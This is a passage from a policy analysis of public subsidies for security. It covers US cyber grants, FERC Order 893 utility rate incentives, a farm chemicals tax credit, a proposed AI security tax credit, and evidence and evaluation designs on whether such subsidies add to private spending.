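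As of early December 2026, the programme's future is uncertain. The federal government is running on a stopgap law that expires on December 11. NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026) explains that this law continues fiscal 2026 funding levels, which is little use to a programme that had no new funding that year. Unless the Senate passes the PILLAR Act before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

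Their chances may improve after that, because Democrats won control of both chambers in November. *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that Bennie Thompson, the incoming chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, has promised to prioritise extending the programme. Hassan is in line to lead the Senate committee where her bill stalled.

### Lasting security or unpaid subscriptions

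Suppose a town buys monitoring software that costs $100,000 a year, and for the first four years it receives a new grant each year with the highest federal share allowed. The town pays $10,000 in the first year, then $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. In the fifth year there is no grant, so it pays the full $100,000, an increase twice as large as the three earlier increases combined.

If the town thinks the software is worth $70,000 a year, it will cancel it after four years. A more gradual decline in the federal share would delay the cancellation but not prevent it. The grants have a lasting effect only if they change what the town is willing or able to pay. Officials might come to value the software after it catches an intruder, or they might need a few years to fit it into the budget.

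Many towns may still be unable to pay. Officials from seven of the nine states and territories that GAO interviewed were worried about sustaining their projects, and one said that smaller municipalities might have to choose between cybersecurity and paving roads. Darby said that local governments would lose subscription monitoring services without more federal money, and Ahern expected some programmes to shut down. Both were asking Congress for money at the time, but Darby's prediction is plausible because subscription services end when payments stop.

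Other purchases last longer. One project proposed in Florida would let a water treatment plant's pump controls keep working when the main controller fails or is attacked. Another would replace outdated radios at a city's water control site and 35 remote wastewater stations. The city would need to maintain the new equipment, but the protection would not end as soon as the grant did. Training is somewhere in between, because employees forget what they learned or leave for other jobs.

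Subscriptions can still be worth buying. Software that detects an intruder within minutes may prevent more harm than a new firewall that nobody monitors. But a temporary grant is a poor way to pay for a subscription unless someone has agreed to take over the bill when the grant ends. One state addressed this by requiring every local applicant to explain how it would continue its project.

Seven of the nine officials planned to use other FEMA grants, but five of them said these would not cover everything. A state could also pay for the services itself. Florida already buys security tools for its local governments through a separate state programme, but its funding has also been unsteady, at $30 million, $40 million and then $15 million over the past three cycles.

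The number of towns that keep paying for the software isn't enough to judge the grants, because some towns may have been willing to buy it without them. Tennessee could reduce this problem by looking at the local governments that had no monitoring when they joined. The share of them still paying for monitoring a year or two after their grants ended would be a much better measure of lasting benefit than the number of devices protected today.

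## Electricity rate incentives and tax credits for security

Electric utilities can usually add the cost of security monitoring software to customers' bills for as long as they use it, whereas a town that bought the same software with a grant has to find the money elsewhere in its budget when the grant ends. Since 2023 the federal government has tried to build on this by letting utilities earn a return on some of their security spending. It has also subsidised security through tax credits, which let companies subtract part of the cost from the tax they owe. Neither method needs a grant office to rank projects or Congress to approve new money every year, but someone still has to decide which spending qualifies.

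### How a utility makes money

Utilities that own power lines generally have no competitors, so regulators limit what they can charge. State commissions set most household rates, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power. Under the usual method, the regulator lets the utility collect enough each year to cover its costs and pay its investors. Leaving out taxes, the formula is:

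annual revenue = expenses + depreciation + (rate base × rate of return)

The rate base is the value of the lines, buildings and other long-lived assets that customers have not yet paid off. Depreciation is the part they pay off each year. The return goes to the lenders and shareholders who financed the assets.

Suppose a utility has $200 million in expenses, $50 million in depreciation, a rate base of $1 billion and an allowed return of 7.5 percent. It collects $325 million a year. If it then hires a security firm for $10 million and the regulator accepts the cost, it collects $335 million. Customers pay the whole bill, and shareholders earn nothing extra. If the utility instead spent $10 million on a substation, it would earn a return until customers had paid off the asset, so it has a reason to prefer buying assets to hiring services.

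### What Order 893 allows

The 2021 infrastructure law that created the state and local cybersecurity grants also required FERC to reward utilities for voluntary security work. FERC's *Incentives for Advanced Cybersecurity Investment* (2023), known as Order 893, lets a utility treat certain security expenses as assets. The utility spreads the cost over up to five years and earns its normal return on the part customers have not yet paid. FERC chose this approach partly because utilities now often rent software they used to buy.

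If the utility in the example treats its $10 million security contract this way, customers pay the following amounts:

| Year | Unpaid balance at start | Repayment | Return at 7.5% | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.45 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.15 | 2.15 |
| Total | | 10 | 2.25 | 12.25 |

*Millions of dollars, before taxes.*

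The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households in utility cases, objected that customers would pay more over five years than if they covered the expense in one. FERC replied that customers also benefit from paying later. Both are right, and which effect is larger depends on what customers could earn on the money in the meantime. The two plans cost the same for customers who could earn 7.5 percent, but for those who could earn only 3 percent in a savings account, the five-year plan is like paying about $11.3 million today.

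The utility's gain is also much smaller than $2.25 million, because it has to raise the $10 million and wait to get it back. Suppose half the money comes from lenders at 5 percent and half from shareholders, who are allowed a 10 percent return. If the shareholders would have accepted 8 percent, their extra profit is 2 percent of $5 million in the first year, or $100,000, and $300,000 over all five years. If they would accept no less than 10 percent, the incentive only covers the cost of waiting.

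### Which spending qualifies

An expense must be voluntary and materially improve the utility's cybersecurity. Work is not voluntary if a law, a mandatory reliability standard, a merger condition or a legal settlement requires it. The work must also differ materially from anything the utility was already doing more than three months before it applied. These rules are stricter than those for the port grants about excluding work that would have happened anyway, but they still allow new work that the utility had already decided to do.

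FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*, a guide for applicants, describes three ways to qualify:

- The utility can choose something from a pre-qualified list, which FERC presumes to be worthwhile unless an objector shows otherwise.
- It can propose something else and prove that it would materially improve security.
- It can comply early with a new reliability standard and collect the incentive until the standard takes effect.

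When it issued the order, FERC put only two items on the pre-qualified list. One is monitoring inside a utility's networks for intruders who have already got in. The other is the Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, in which utilities exchange information about threats.

There is a good case for subsidising information sharing, since it also protects other participants and their customers. But FERC lets utilities claim the incentive for future costs no matter how long they have belonged to the programme, and without the usual five-year limit. California's utility commission and state water project objected that a utility that had already joined, and could recover its annual costs through ordinary rates, did not need an extra incentive. FERC answered that Congress had told it to encourage participation, so all participants should be eligible. The extra return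 probably does little to increase participation among existing members.

For other work, a utility can claim expenses from the first five years after approval and spread each year's expenses over up to five years. A utility that spent $10 million in each of the five years would collect $11.25 million in returns over nine years. The incentive ends early if the work becomes mandatory. If that happened two years into the example of a single $10 million expense, customers would pay the remaining $6 million at once, and the utility would lose $900,000 in later returns.

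Reliability standards may already limit the value of the list. CIP-015-1, one of the standards FERC (2026) described in an April notice, aims to improve the detection of unauthorised network activity. This overlaps with the network monitoring on the list, so once a utility must comply with the standard, it can no longer earn the incentive for the same work.

The Maryland and Pennsylvania utility commissions warned that paying utilities to comply early with new standards would encourage the industry to delay those standards, because utilities could earn the incentive for longer. FERC accepted that the experts who draft a standard might ask for more time than utilities needed, but said it would check whether the timetable was reasonable before approving the standard.

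### The bonus that FERC dropped

FERC had originally proposed a larger reward as well. A utility that made a qualifying capital investment, such as security equipment, could have earned an extra two percentage points (200 basis points) of return on the part of the investment funded by shareholders. On a $10 million investment paid off over five years and half funded by shareholders, this would have come to $300,000.

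Several consumer advocates and state regulators opposed the bonus. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel called it unreasonably costly and suggested 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points instead. The Michigan Public Service Commission argued that the financial risk of a cyberattack already gave utilities a much stronger reason to invest than the bonus would. A group of utilities that depend on other companies' transmission lines pointed out that Duke Energy had already invested more than $137 million in its cybersecurity programme. Dominion Energy Virginia had state approval to spend $910.3 million over ten years on cybersecurity, physical security and telecommunications. Large utilities can therefore finance security through ordinary rates, although these two companies may not have spent enough.

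FERC dropped the bonus in the final order, concluding that the return on expenses was enough encouragement. It rejected a request from public power utilities and the California agencies to limit that return to half of eligible expenses, reasoning that the amounts were often small and a limit might leave too little incentive.

Commissioner James Danly dissented and called the order "a tepid response to a clear Congressional mandate." He quoted Willie Phillips, by then FERC's chairman, who had written in 2022 that anything less than the original proposal would probably not persuade utilities to act.

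### No applications in the first year

Order 893 took effect in July 2023. FERC had estimated that about 50 of the roughly 1,669 eligible utilities would apply each year. By late September 2024 none had, according to *Why Haven’t FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities* (2024), an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

The most convincing reason it gives is that the reward is too small for the trouble. Most security investments probably cost a few million dollars, and a utility must make a complex rate filing that others can contest. If FERC sent a dispute to a hearing, the legal fees could easily exceed the gain.

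The reward shrinks further when security protects the whole company, because only the share of the cost that belongs to FERC-regulated business goes into FERC's rates. If that share is 10 percent, the shareholders' extra profit in the example above falls from $300,000 to $30,000. FERC estimates that, without a legal dispute, the paperwork costs $7,280 for the application and $3,640 for each annual report, or $25,480 with five reports.

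Morgan Lewis also blames the short pre-qualified list and the treatment of companies that sell power at market prices. These companies can earn the incentive only on sales at cost-based rates, which would require them to set up complicated accounts. Danly noted that FERC had counted more than 2,500 sellers with permission to charge market rates. FERC's follow-up order, *Docket No. RM22-19-001* (2023), addressed separate sales by these companies at cost-based rates, but their sales at market prices still earn no incentive.

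The lack of applications shows that utilities did not find the incentive worth claiming, but they may still have done the security work and recovered the cost through regular rates. A larger return would attract applicants, but some would collect it for work they had already planned.

The utility company AEP suggested a bonus of half a percentage point on a utility's whole transmission business, instead of on its security investments alone. For a utility with a $5 billion transmission rate base, half of it financed by shareholders, the bonus would be worth $12.5 million a year. A utility would certainly apply for that, but customers would pay the same $12.5 million whether the qualifying security programme cost $1 million or $50 million.

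FERC also considered tying rates to results, such as the number and severity of cyber incidents, but decided this was premature because it is hard to observe whether a security investment has worked. Danly thought FERC could have let utilities propose their own measures. A reward for few incidents would need careful design, because a utility that fails to notice intruders would also report few incidents.

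### A tax credit for farm chemicals

A tax credit directly reduces a company's tax bill, while a deduction or exemption reduces its taxable income. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a $100 credit saves $100 and a $100 exemption saves $21.

In 2008 Congress created a credit for businesses that protect farm chemicals, some of which criminals can turn into explosives or illegal drugs. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 45O. Agricultural chemicals security credit*, a business could claim 30 percent of its qualifying costs, up to $100,000 per site and $2 million per taxpayer each year. The costs included tank locks, fences, lighting, cameras, computer security and chemical additives that make a product useless for crime. According to The Tax Adviser, the credit could apply from the production of the chemicals to their use on a farm.

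The credit covered spending from May 23, 2008 to the end of 2012. A site's limit fell by any credits it had earned in the previous five years, so a site could in effect earn at most $100,000 over the life of the credit. A site reached this limit after spending about $333,000, and the credit gave its owner no reason to spend more.

The credit applied from the first dollar spent, regardless of the business's earlier spending. A distributor could claim $60,000 on $200,000 of cameras and fences it had already planned to buy.

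A business that owed no tax could not collect the credit in cash. According to the accounting firm Anchin (2011), the business could apply the credit to the previous year's tax or save it for up to 20 years. Policymakers can learn from the credit's design, but there appear to be no published figures on how many businesses claimed it or how much it cost the Treasury.

### The proposed AI security credit

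In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit for AI developers and tried to persuade Republicans to include it in that year's budget bill. Axios reported that lawmakers would probably find a financial incentive easier to accept than new rules on AI, which Republicans had almost no interest in passing. Congress passed the budget bill in July without the credit.

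Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a tax credit of 25 percent of qualifying research spending. To claim it, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the previous year, publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and maintain a public policy on how it manages the risks of its models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the credit, which would end after ten years.

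Haykel's proposal in *AI Security Tax Incentives* leaves it unclear how much a company would receive. He gives the example of a fictional developer, Matrix, that spends $40 million on qualifying research. He applies the 25 percent rate to the whole $40 million, which gives $10 million, so exceeding last year's spending affects only whether Matrix qualifies. But he then describes the $10 million as income that Matrix can exempt from tax, which would save it only $2.1 million. If Matrix had spent $30 million the year before and the credit covered only the increase, it would receive $2.5 million.

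### A company that is growing anyway

Suppose a developer spent $40 million on qualifying research last year and already plans to double that spending every year. The table compares a credit on all its spending with two credits on only the increase, one measured from the previous year and the other from the original $40 million.

| Year | Planned spending | Credit on all spending | Credit on increase since last year | Credit on spending above $40 million |
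|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 320 | 80 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 560 | 140 | 70 | 110 |

*Millions of dollars, at a rate of 25 percent.*

If the company only carries out its plan, all of this money is a windfall. A credit on all spending still gives it a reason to spend more, because each additional $1 million costs it only $750,000. Crediting only the increase from the previous year halves the cost of the credit but removes most of that reason, because spending more this year raises next year's baseline. An extra $1 million earns the company $250,000 now but reduces next year's credit by the same amount, so at an interest rate of 10 percent it gains only about $23,000. A fixed baseline keeps the full incentive at a cost between the other two, but over time it becomes a less accurate estimate of what the company would have spent without the credit.

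Under Haykel's version, a company that spent $40 million last year gets nothing if it spends the same again, but just over $10 million if it spends $40.1 million. Ordinary inflation would often raise its spending enough to qualify. The company could also spend $20 million one year and $60 million the next, instead of $40 million in both, and collect $15 million in the second year for the same total amount of research.

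### A company with no taxable profit

An AI developer can have billions of dollars in revenue and still owe no tax if it spends even more on chips and staff, so an ordinary tax credit would not help it right away. If it could save a $10 million credit for future years, as farm businesses could, and first owed tax in ten years, the credit would be worth about $3.9 million today at an interest rate of 10 percent. A developer owned by a large profitable company could use the full $10 million immediately, although it probably needs the help less.

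Haykel suggests that loss-making developers might receive the credit in cash or be allowed to sell it. A credit paid in cash becomes a grant that the tax office pays automatically. If a developer sold a $10 million credit to a profitable company for 90 cents on the dollar, the developer would receive $9 million, the buyer would gain $1 million, and the Treasury would still lose $10 million.

### Relabelling engineering as security

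The credit would cover research in eight areas: AI security, safety, alignment, governance, transparency, data privacy, fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. Only part of this research concerns hardening. A developer could claim the credit for studying how people work with chatbots without doing more to protect its model weights from theft. Guards and locked server rooms might not qualify, because they are not research.

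Much of the list also overlaps with ordinary product development. Alignment, for example, includes getting a model to do what its users want, and "effective human-AI interaction" could describe much of the design work on a coding assistant. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on security research and $1 billion on product engineering. If it relabels 2 percent of the engineering, its qualifying spending rises to $60 million with no new work. Under Haykel's version, the developer would receive $15 million. A credit on the increase since last year would pay $5 million, and the developer would have to relabel more work to collect again the next year.

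The farm chemicals credit was less exposed to this, because an auditor can easily check that a business put a lock on a tank. An IRS auditor would find it much harder to judge whether an engineer spent March making a model safer or more useful, especially if the same work did both. The proposal would let the IRS consult technical agencies such as NIST. A short list of approved measures would also help, but FERC's experience suggests a list can become too short to interest anyone.

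The publication rule would discourage some relabelling, since companies would not want to reveal their product plans to competitors. It also strengthens the case for a subsidy, because other developers could use the findings without paying for them. But the rule suits general research better than the defence of a particular company. Publishing details of how a developer protects its weights would help thieves, and without those details outsiders could not judge whether the work deserved the credit.

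### Customers or taxpayers

The table shows who would initially pay for $10 million of security under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Customers | Taxpayers | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utility rates | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Order 893, over five years | 12.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Farm chemicals credit, one site | 0 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Farm chemicals credit, 30 equal sites in one year | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| AI credit on all spending | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
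| AI credit as exempt income | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

*Millions of dollars, rounded, before ordinary tax deductions. Companies that sell at market prices may pass some of their share on to customers.*

Charging electricity customers for security is reasonable when they are the main people who would lose power, but the cost per customer depends heavily on the utility's size. Divided equally, $12.25 million comes to about $12 each for a million customers and $245 each for 50,000. Poorer households also tend to spend a larger share of their income on electricity. And if an attack on one utility could black out neighbouring states, people there would benefit from protection they had not paid for.

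Taxpayers are better suited to pay for protection against harm that could occur anywhere in the country, but a tax credit makes it harder for them to see what their money buys. Utilities that use Order 893 must report each year on what they bought, although they can keep sensitive details confidential. Tax returns are secret, so the public might never learn which AI developers had claimed a credit or for how much. The AI proposal also does not cap the total cost. A developer with $1 billion in qualifying research could claim $250 million a year.

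Order 893 would be hard to copy for AI, because AI developers have no regulated rates and their customers can leave. The closest equivalent in electricity is a power plant that sells at market prices. The trade association for these plants asked FERC to let them recover their security costs separately. The California agencies replied that this could interfere with competition, and FERC refused the request.

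## Evidence on whether subsidies add to private spending or replace it

To tell whether a security grant added protection, an evaluator needs to compare companies that received one with similar companies that did not. The evaluator also needs figures from before the grant, in case the two groups already differed, and a measure of security itself, because a company can spend more without becoming harder to break into.

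No published study of security grants to private companies appears to have all of these. The closest ones come from Europe, where several governments have paid for small companies' cybersecurity and then tried to evaluate the results. Researchers have done better studies of subsidies for business research and for hiring police officers.

### European cybersecurity grants

In 2023 and 2024 Finland gave 50 small and medium-sized companies up to €60,000 each to improve their cybersecurity, and required them to pay at least a quarter of the cost. Traficom's *Impact evaluation of the financial support provided by the National Coordination Centre* (2025) surveyed the companies, and 44 replied. Twenty-eight percent said they would have done little or none of the work without the grant, 65 percent said some of it or a smaller version, and 7 percent said most or all of it.

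The evaluators concluded that the grants had clear additionality. But the companies had an interest in saying the grants made a difference, and "some of the work" could mean a tenth of it or nearly half. Also, 73 percent said the grant had significantly sped up the work, so part of the added security may be work they would have done a year or two later.

The survey also asked which protections the companies had before and after the grant. They started behind the Finnish average in areas such as network monitoring and security testing, and finished ahead of it overall. However, the evaluators did not check how much similar companies improved over the same period. They could have asked the unsuccessful applicants, since the programme turned down 133 of the 170 applications in its second round.

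Britain has a comparison group but no baseline. Its government backs Cyber Essentials, a certificate covering five basic kinds of protection, and pays for some small organisations to get it. These have included charities and legal aid firms (Computer Weekly, *Vulnerable organisations to get free Cyber Essentials support*) and AI developers with fewer than 50 staff (techUK, *NCSC Funded Cyber Essentials Plus Scheme*).

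The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by Britain's science and technology department, surveyed 606 organisations that had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Certified organisations thought they would very likely have adopted the protections anyway. They were also more worried about attacks (5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7), so the two groups probably differed before anyone was certified. The executive summary gives no separate results for organisations whose certificates the government paid for.

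A lower rate of insurance claims among certified organisations does not prove that the Cyber Essentials scheme works, because careful organisations are more likely both to get a certificate and to avoid breaches. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to make a claim, and that this proved the scheme worked.

Ireland paid 80 percent of the cost of security improvements at small companies. The Irish NCSC's *NCSC NCC-IE Cyber Security Improvement Grant* (2026) reports 50 grants worth €1.74 million from 116 applications. It concludes that security improved at all 50 companies but gives no measurements. To qualify, a company must already have had an independent security review, which cost €3,000. Repeating the review at 25 successful and 25 unsuccessful applicants would have cost about €150,000, or 9 percent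 of the grant money, and would have allowed a before-and-after comparison.

### Subsidies for business research

Economists have studied research subsidies for decades because companies often benefit from research they did not pay for. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 33 sets of results. In 11 of them, public money on balance replaced private research spending. Replacement appeared in 9 of the 19 studies of companies or parts of companies, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries.

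Public and private research money both go to industries with promising technology, so they can rise together even if neither causes the other. Government funding can also push up researchers' pay, in which case private spending rises without producing more research. The same problems would affect a study of total security spending, since a wave of attacks can lead governments and companies to spend more at the same time. David and colleagues declined to draw a general conclusion, partly because few of the studies they reviewed resembled a proper experiment.

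Later researchers found better comparisons. The US Energy Department ranks small companies that apply for research grants and funds those above a cut-off, so economists can compare applicants just above and just below it, as suggested earlier for port grants. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used it to study the department's first-stage grants, usually about $150,000. Winning one roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital (from 10 to 19 percent in the 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*) and increased its patents and revenue. These grants therefore attracted private money instead of replacing it.

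The second-stage grants, of about $1 million, had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell explains that almost 40 percent of first-stage winners did not apply for the second stage, and that companies that had raised venture capital were overrepresented among them. The result may therefore reflect who applied as well as the size of the grant. Among larger companies that won many grants, public money seemed to replace private investment.

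Tax relief can also increase research. In 2008 Britain changed the size limit for its more generous research tax relief so that companies with assets below €86 million could qualify. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared companies just below the limit with those just above it. The two groups had filed similar numbers of patents before the change, but afterwards those just below the limit filed roughly 5 percent more, according to the American Economic Association. The effects lasted up to seven years.

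An earlier version of the study, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, estimated that a 1 percent fall in the cost of research led these companies to do about 2.6 percent more of it. If that ratio held for a 10 percent fall, a company that had been spending £10 million would do £12.6 million worth of research. It would pay £11.3 million of this and the government £1.3 million, so the company's own spending would rise.

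When the ratio is below 1, a subsidy replaces some of the company's own money, as the 50 percent match did for the imaginary company in the spending model. There seems to be no published estimate of the ratio for security, although few numbers would be more useful for predicting a subsidy's effect.

Innovate UK (2026), Britain's innovation agency, compared companies that won its Smart Grants with rejected applicants. The grants raised annual research spending by 5.4 percent and research employment by 7.1 percent. How much of the grant money added to total research spending depends on the size of the grants. If the average grant equalled 10 percent of a company's annual research spending, a 5.4 percent rise would mean that nearly half of the grant money had replaced the company's own.

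### Police hiring grants

Since 1994 the US government's Community Oriented Policing Services (COPS) program has helped local police departments hire officers. Its grants go to cities, not companies, but researchers have measured both how many officers they added and what happened to crime.

Evans and Owens (2007), in *COPS and crime*, used data on 2,074 cities from 1990 to 2001 and found that a city's force grew by 0.70 officers for each officer that a grant paid for. The grants normally covered only 75 percent of the cost of each officer. If all officers cost the same, the federal government paid the equivalent of 7.5 full salaries for every ten funded officers, and cities added seven officers. Nearly all the federal money therefore went into larger forces. The cities' own 25 percent mostly did not add to police spending, which suggests that they met the match with money they would have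 spent on police anyway.

Evans and Owens also found that the added officers reduced car thefts, burglaries, robberies and serious assaults. The overall effect on crime was modest. GAO estimated that the program accounted for about 7 percent of the fall in violent crime between 1993 and 2000.

In 2009, during the recession, Congress gave the program $1 billion, and the new grants covered an officer's full entry-level pay for three years. Officials scored applications and funded those above a cut-off. Mello (2019), in *More COPS, less crime*, compared cities above the cut-off with those below it. Relative to the rejected cities, the funded cities saw police numbers rise by 3.2 percent and the cost of crime to victims fall by 3.5 percent.

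In Mello's 2018 working paper, police numbers after 2009 rose only slightly in the cities that won grants but fell sharply in the cities that were rejected. Without the rejected cities as a comparison group, an evaluator might have concluded that the grants had achieved almost nothing.

The average grant paid for 1.7 officers per 10,000 residents, and cities that won grants had about 0.7 more officers per 10,000 residents than they would have had without them. The second figure is an average over six years and the grants lasted three, so the gap doesn't mean that cities diverted more than half the money. Mello estimated that each added officer cost about $185,000 a year and prevented about $352,000 in harm to victims, although under more cautious assumptions the costs exceeded the benefits.

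Police spending per resident did not measurably rise in the cities for which Mello had figures, even though the number of officers rose. The spending data may have been too noisy to show an increase, or cities may have saved money elsewhere in their police budgets. A study of security grants would need to count guards, cameras and monitored computers as well as spending.

Other studies of the grants found broadly similar results. Weisburst (2019), in *Safety in Police Numbers*, studied nearly 7,000 municipalities and accounted for which ones chose to apply. According to Mello, Weisburst found that forces grew by about 0.65 officers for each officer the grants funded.

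*The Effects of COPS Office Funding on Sworn Force Levels* (Cook, Kapustin and colleagues, 2017) compared cities just above and just below the 2009 cut-off and estimated much larger falls in crime, but with a wide margin of error. Mello warned that cities just above the cut-off were larger and had higher unemployment than those just below it, and so relied mainly on changes over time.

### Which subsidies add the most

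Subsidies seem to add the most when the recipient is short of cash, probably because a company with plenty of cash has already started any project it considers worthwhile. Howell found stronger effects for companies short of cash, and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that these companies accounted for the large effects of the British tax relief. There are exceptions, such as the for-profit hospitals that responded strongly to HITECH.

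A subsidy programme can unintentionally exclude companies that are short of cash. The Netherlands pays small businesses half the price of certain cybersecurity purchases, up to €1,250. After a positive evaluation, the government began to require proof of payment with each application instead of a price quote, according to a letter published by the Dutch parliament. This ensures that the purchase is real, but companies must now pay the full price before they know whether they will get the subsidy. Those that can't afford this may not apply, and those that do apply have shown that they were willing to pay without a guaranteed subsidy.

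A subsidy also adds more if it pays for a project that would not otherwise start. This is the most likely reason Howell's first-stage grants worked so well, since many of the companies were young and needed money to try a new technology. Howell and colleagues found that results also depend on how a programme invites projects. US Air Force grants for narrowly defined technologies had no measurable effect, while grants that let companies propose their own ideas made both venture capital and military use of the technology more likely. These open competitions also attracted more companies new to defence work. An open security programme might attract new applicants too, but it would make it easier for a company to propose work it had already planned.

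According to economic theory, subsidies work better when they lower the price of the next purchase than when they reward purchases already planned. None of these studies compares the two kinds directly, but Howell describes a subsidy of the second kind that performed badly. Most American states offer tax credits to angel investors, people who put their own money into young companies. The credits raised the number of these investments by about 18 percent but did not appear to create high-tech companies or jobs. Investors often used the credits for deals that would have happened anyway, in part by labelling stakes held by insiders or relatives as angel investments.

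### From research and policing to security

Studies of research subsidies probably overstate how well subsidies would work for security. Successful research earns money, so a grant can attract investors and lead a company to spend more of its own. Security mostly prevents losses, and investors rarely choose a company for its security. The finding about cash-poor recipients is more likely to apply to security, since a small utility without spare cash can't buy monitoring software, however useful it would be.

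Policing is closer to security because officers, like guards, are there to prevent harm. But the size of the effect on crime is little guide to attacks by foreign states. Cook and colleagues found that arrests fell along with crime, which the COPS Office takes as a sign that the added officers worked mainly by deterring criminals. Hackers who work for a foreign government and never leave their home country have much less reason to fear arrest.

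Serious breaches are also much rarer than crimes, so a grant's effect on them is harder to detect. Suppose 1 percent of companies suffer a serious breach each year and a grant halves that risk. An evaluator would expect 2.5 breaches among 500 companies with grants and 5 among 500 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect within a year at the usual 5 percent significance level, the evaluator would need about 4,700 companies in each group.

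Security Management's *Toename ICT-veiligheidsmaatregelen onder bedrijven* reports that 28 percent of companies in a Dutch government cybersecurity network had experienced an incident, compared with 25 percent of a reference group. This is not good evidence that joining the network made companies less safe, because the difference was only about ten incidents and may be chance, and companies with better monitoring may also report more breaches.

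### Building a test into a new programme

A new programme could avoid many of these problems by planning its evaluation before awarding any money. Every applicant would report its recent security spending and the work it had already planned, and agree to answer the same questions later whether or not it received a grant. This need not cost much. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister van Economische Zaken van 10 juli 2025* (2025), the rules for the Dutch subsidy, allows ten minutes per applicant for evaluation questions. For the 1,100 expected applicants, this time is valued at €9,900, about 1 percent of the €1 million budget.

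The programme could then score the applications, fund them from the top, and follow companies on both sides of the cut-off. FEMA could do this with its port grants, because it lacks the money to fund some qualified port projects. Reviewers should finish scoring before anyone knows where the cut-off will fall, so that they cannot adjust a score to get a favoured applicant over it. The results would apply mainly to companies near the cut-off, and those with the highest scores might respond differently.

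A lottery among qualified applicants gives a cleaner comparison, because chance alone decides who gets a grant. Suppose 200 qualified companies apply for 100 grants of $50,000. Over the next two years, the winners spend an average of $180,000 on security, including the grant, and the losers spend an average of $150,000. The average grant then added $30,000 to security spending and replaced $20,000 that the company would have spent itself.

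Howell notes that officials are usually reluctant to run experiments, and a lottery may seem irresponsible if some applicants are in much more danger than others. Officials could fund the most urgent cases, reject the weakest, and draw lots only among those in between. Such a lottery would have suited the first round of the Dutch subsidy. According to Officiële Bekendmakingen, that round had a budget of €300,000 and was oversubscribed after three weeks.

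If applicants who lose a grant lottery expect to win the following year, they may postpone work they would otherwise have paid for. The grants would then seem to add more to private spending than they do. Evaluators could check for this by comparing what the losers spent with the plans they submitted before the lottery.

To measure security directly, the programme could hire independent testers to try to break into a sample of grant winners and losers, once before the grants and again a year or two later. The testers should not know which companies won, and would record whether they reached a target such as the customer database, how long it took, and whether anyone noticed. If they succeeded against 80 percent of the losers and 60 percent of the winners, about 80 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference, compared with 4,700 when counting real breaches. The tests would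 also avoid the problem of attackers moving from protected companies to unprotected ones, since the testers would attack both groups equally.

The first test may improve security by showing a company its weaknesses. Testing another group of companies only at the end would measure this effect. If the effect is large, the government might do better to offer free tests to many companies than grants to a few. But even skilled testers cannot show in a few weeks whether a company would withstand a foreign intelligence agency that can bribe its staff and keep trying for years.

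There are too few frontier AI developers for a lottery or a cut-off to reveal much. A government could instead obtain a developer's approved security budget before announcing a subsidy, pay only for measures outside that budget, and randomly choose which of the developer's sites get them first. Break-in tests at each site would help show whether the measures worked, but not whether the developer would have paid for them anyway, because it could move money saved at one site to another.

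## Conditions attached to public money

A government that helps pay for a company's fence can attach conditions to the money. It might require the company to keep up its own security spending, open its accounts to auditors, or let testers try to climb the fence. Most such conditions serve one of four purposes.

| Purpose | Typical conditions | How officials check | How recipients get around them |
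|---|---|---|---|
| Adding security that would not otherwise exist | Match, supplanting ban, maintenance of effort | Compare budgets before and after the grant | Count planned spending as the match, or drop a planned increase |
| Protecting the money | Limits on allowable costs, audits, repayment | Inspect invoices, payrolls and equipment | Charge shared staff entirely to the grant |
| Buying results | Security standards, break-in tests, incident reports | Read certificates, test results and reports | Certify only part of the network, or avoid looking for intruders |
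| Serving other policies | Childcare, local hiring, immigration enforcement | Collect plans and signed promises | Promise more than they deliver |

### Supplanting bans and maintenance of effort

A ban on supplanting depends on what the recipient would have spent without the grant, while a maintenance-of-effort requirement compares the recipient's spending only with an earlier period, usually the previous year.

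Suppose a growing company and a town with falling tax revenue each spent $500,000 on security last year, and each now receives a $200,000 grant.

| | Growing company | Town losing revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Own spending last year | 500 | 500 |
| Own spending this year if there were no grant | 700 | 300 |
| Own spending this year with the grant | 500 | 300 |
| Total spending with the grant | 700 | 500 |
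| Security added by the grant | 0 | 200 |
| Meets maintenance of effort? | Yes | No |

*Thousands of dollars.*

The company has broken the supplanting ban because it used the grant to pay for an increase it had already planned. The town has obeyed the ban because it would have cut its budget anyway. But an auditor sees only what each spent last year and this year, and on those figures the town appears to have broken the ban and the company appears to have obeyed it. Maintenance of effort is easy to check because it relies on the same figures, but this also means it gives the wrong result in both cases.

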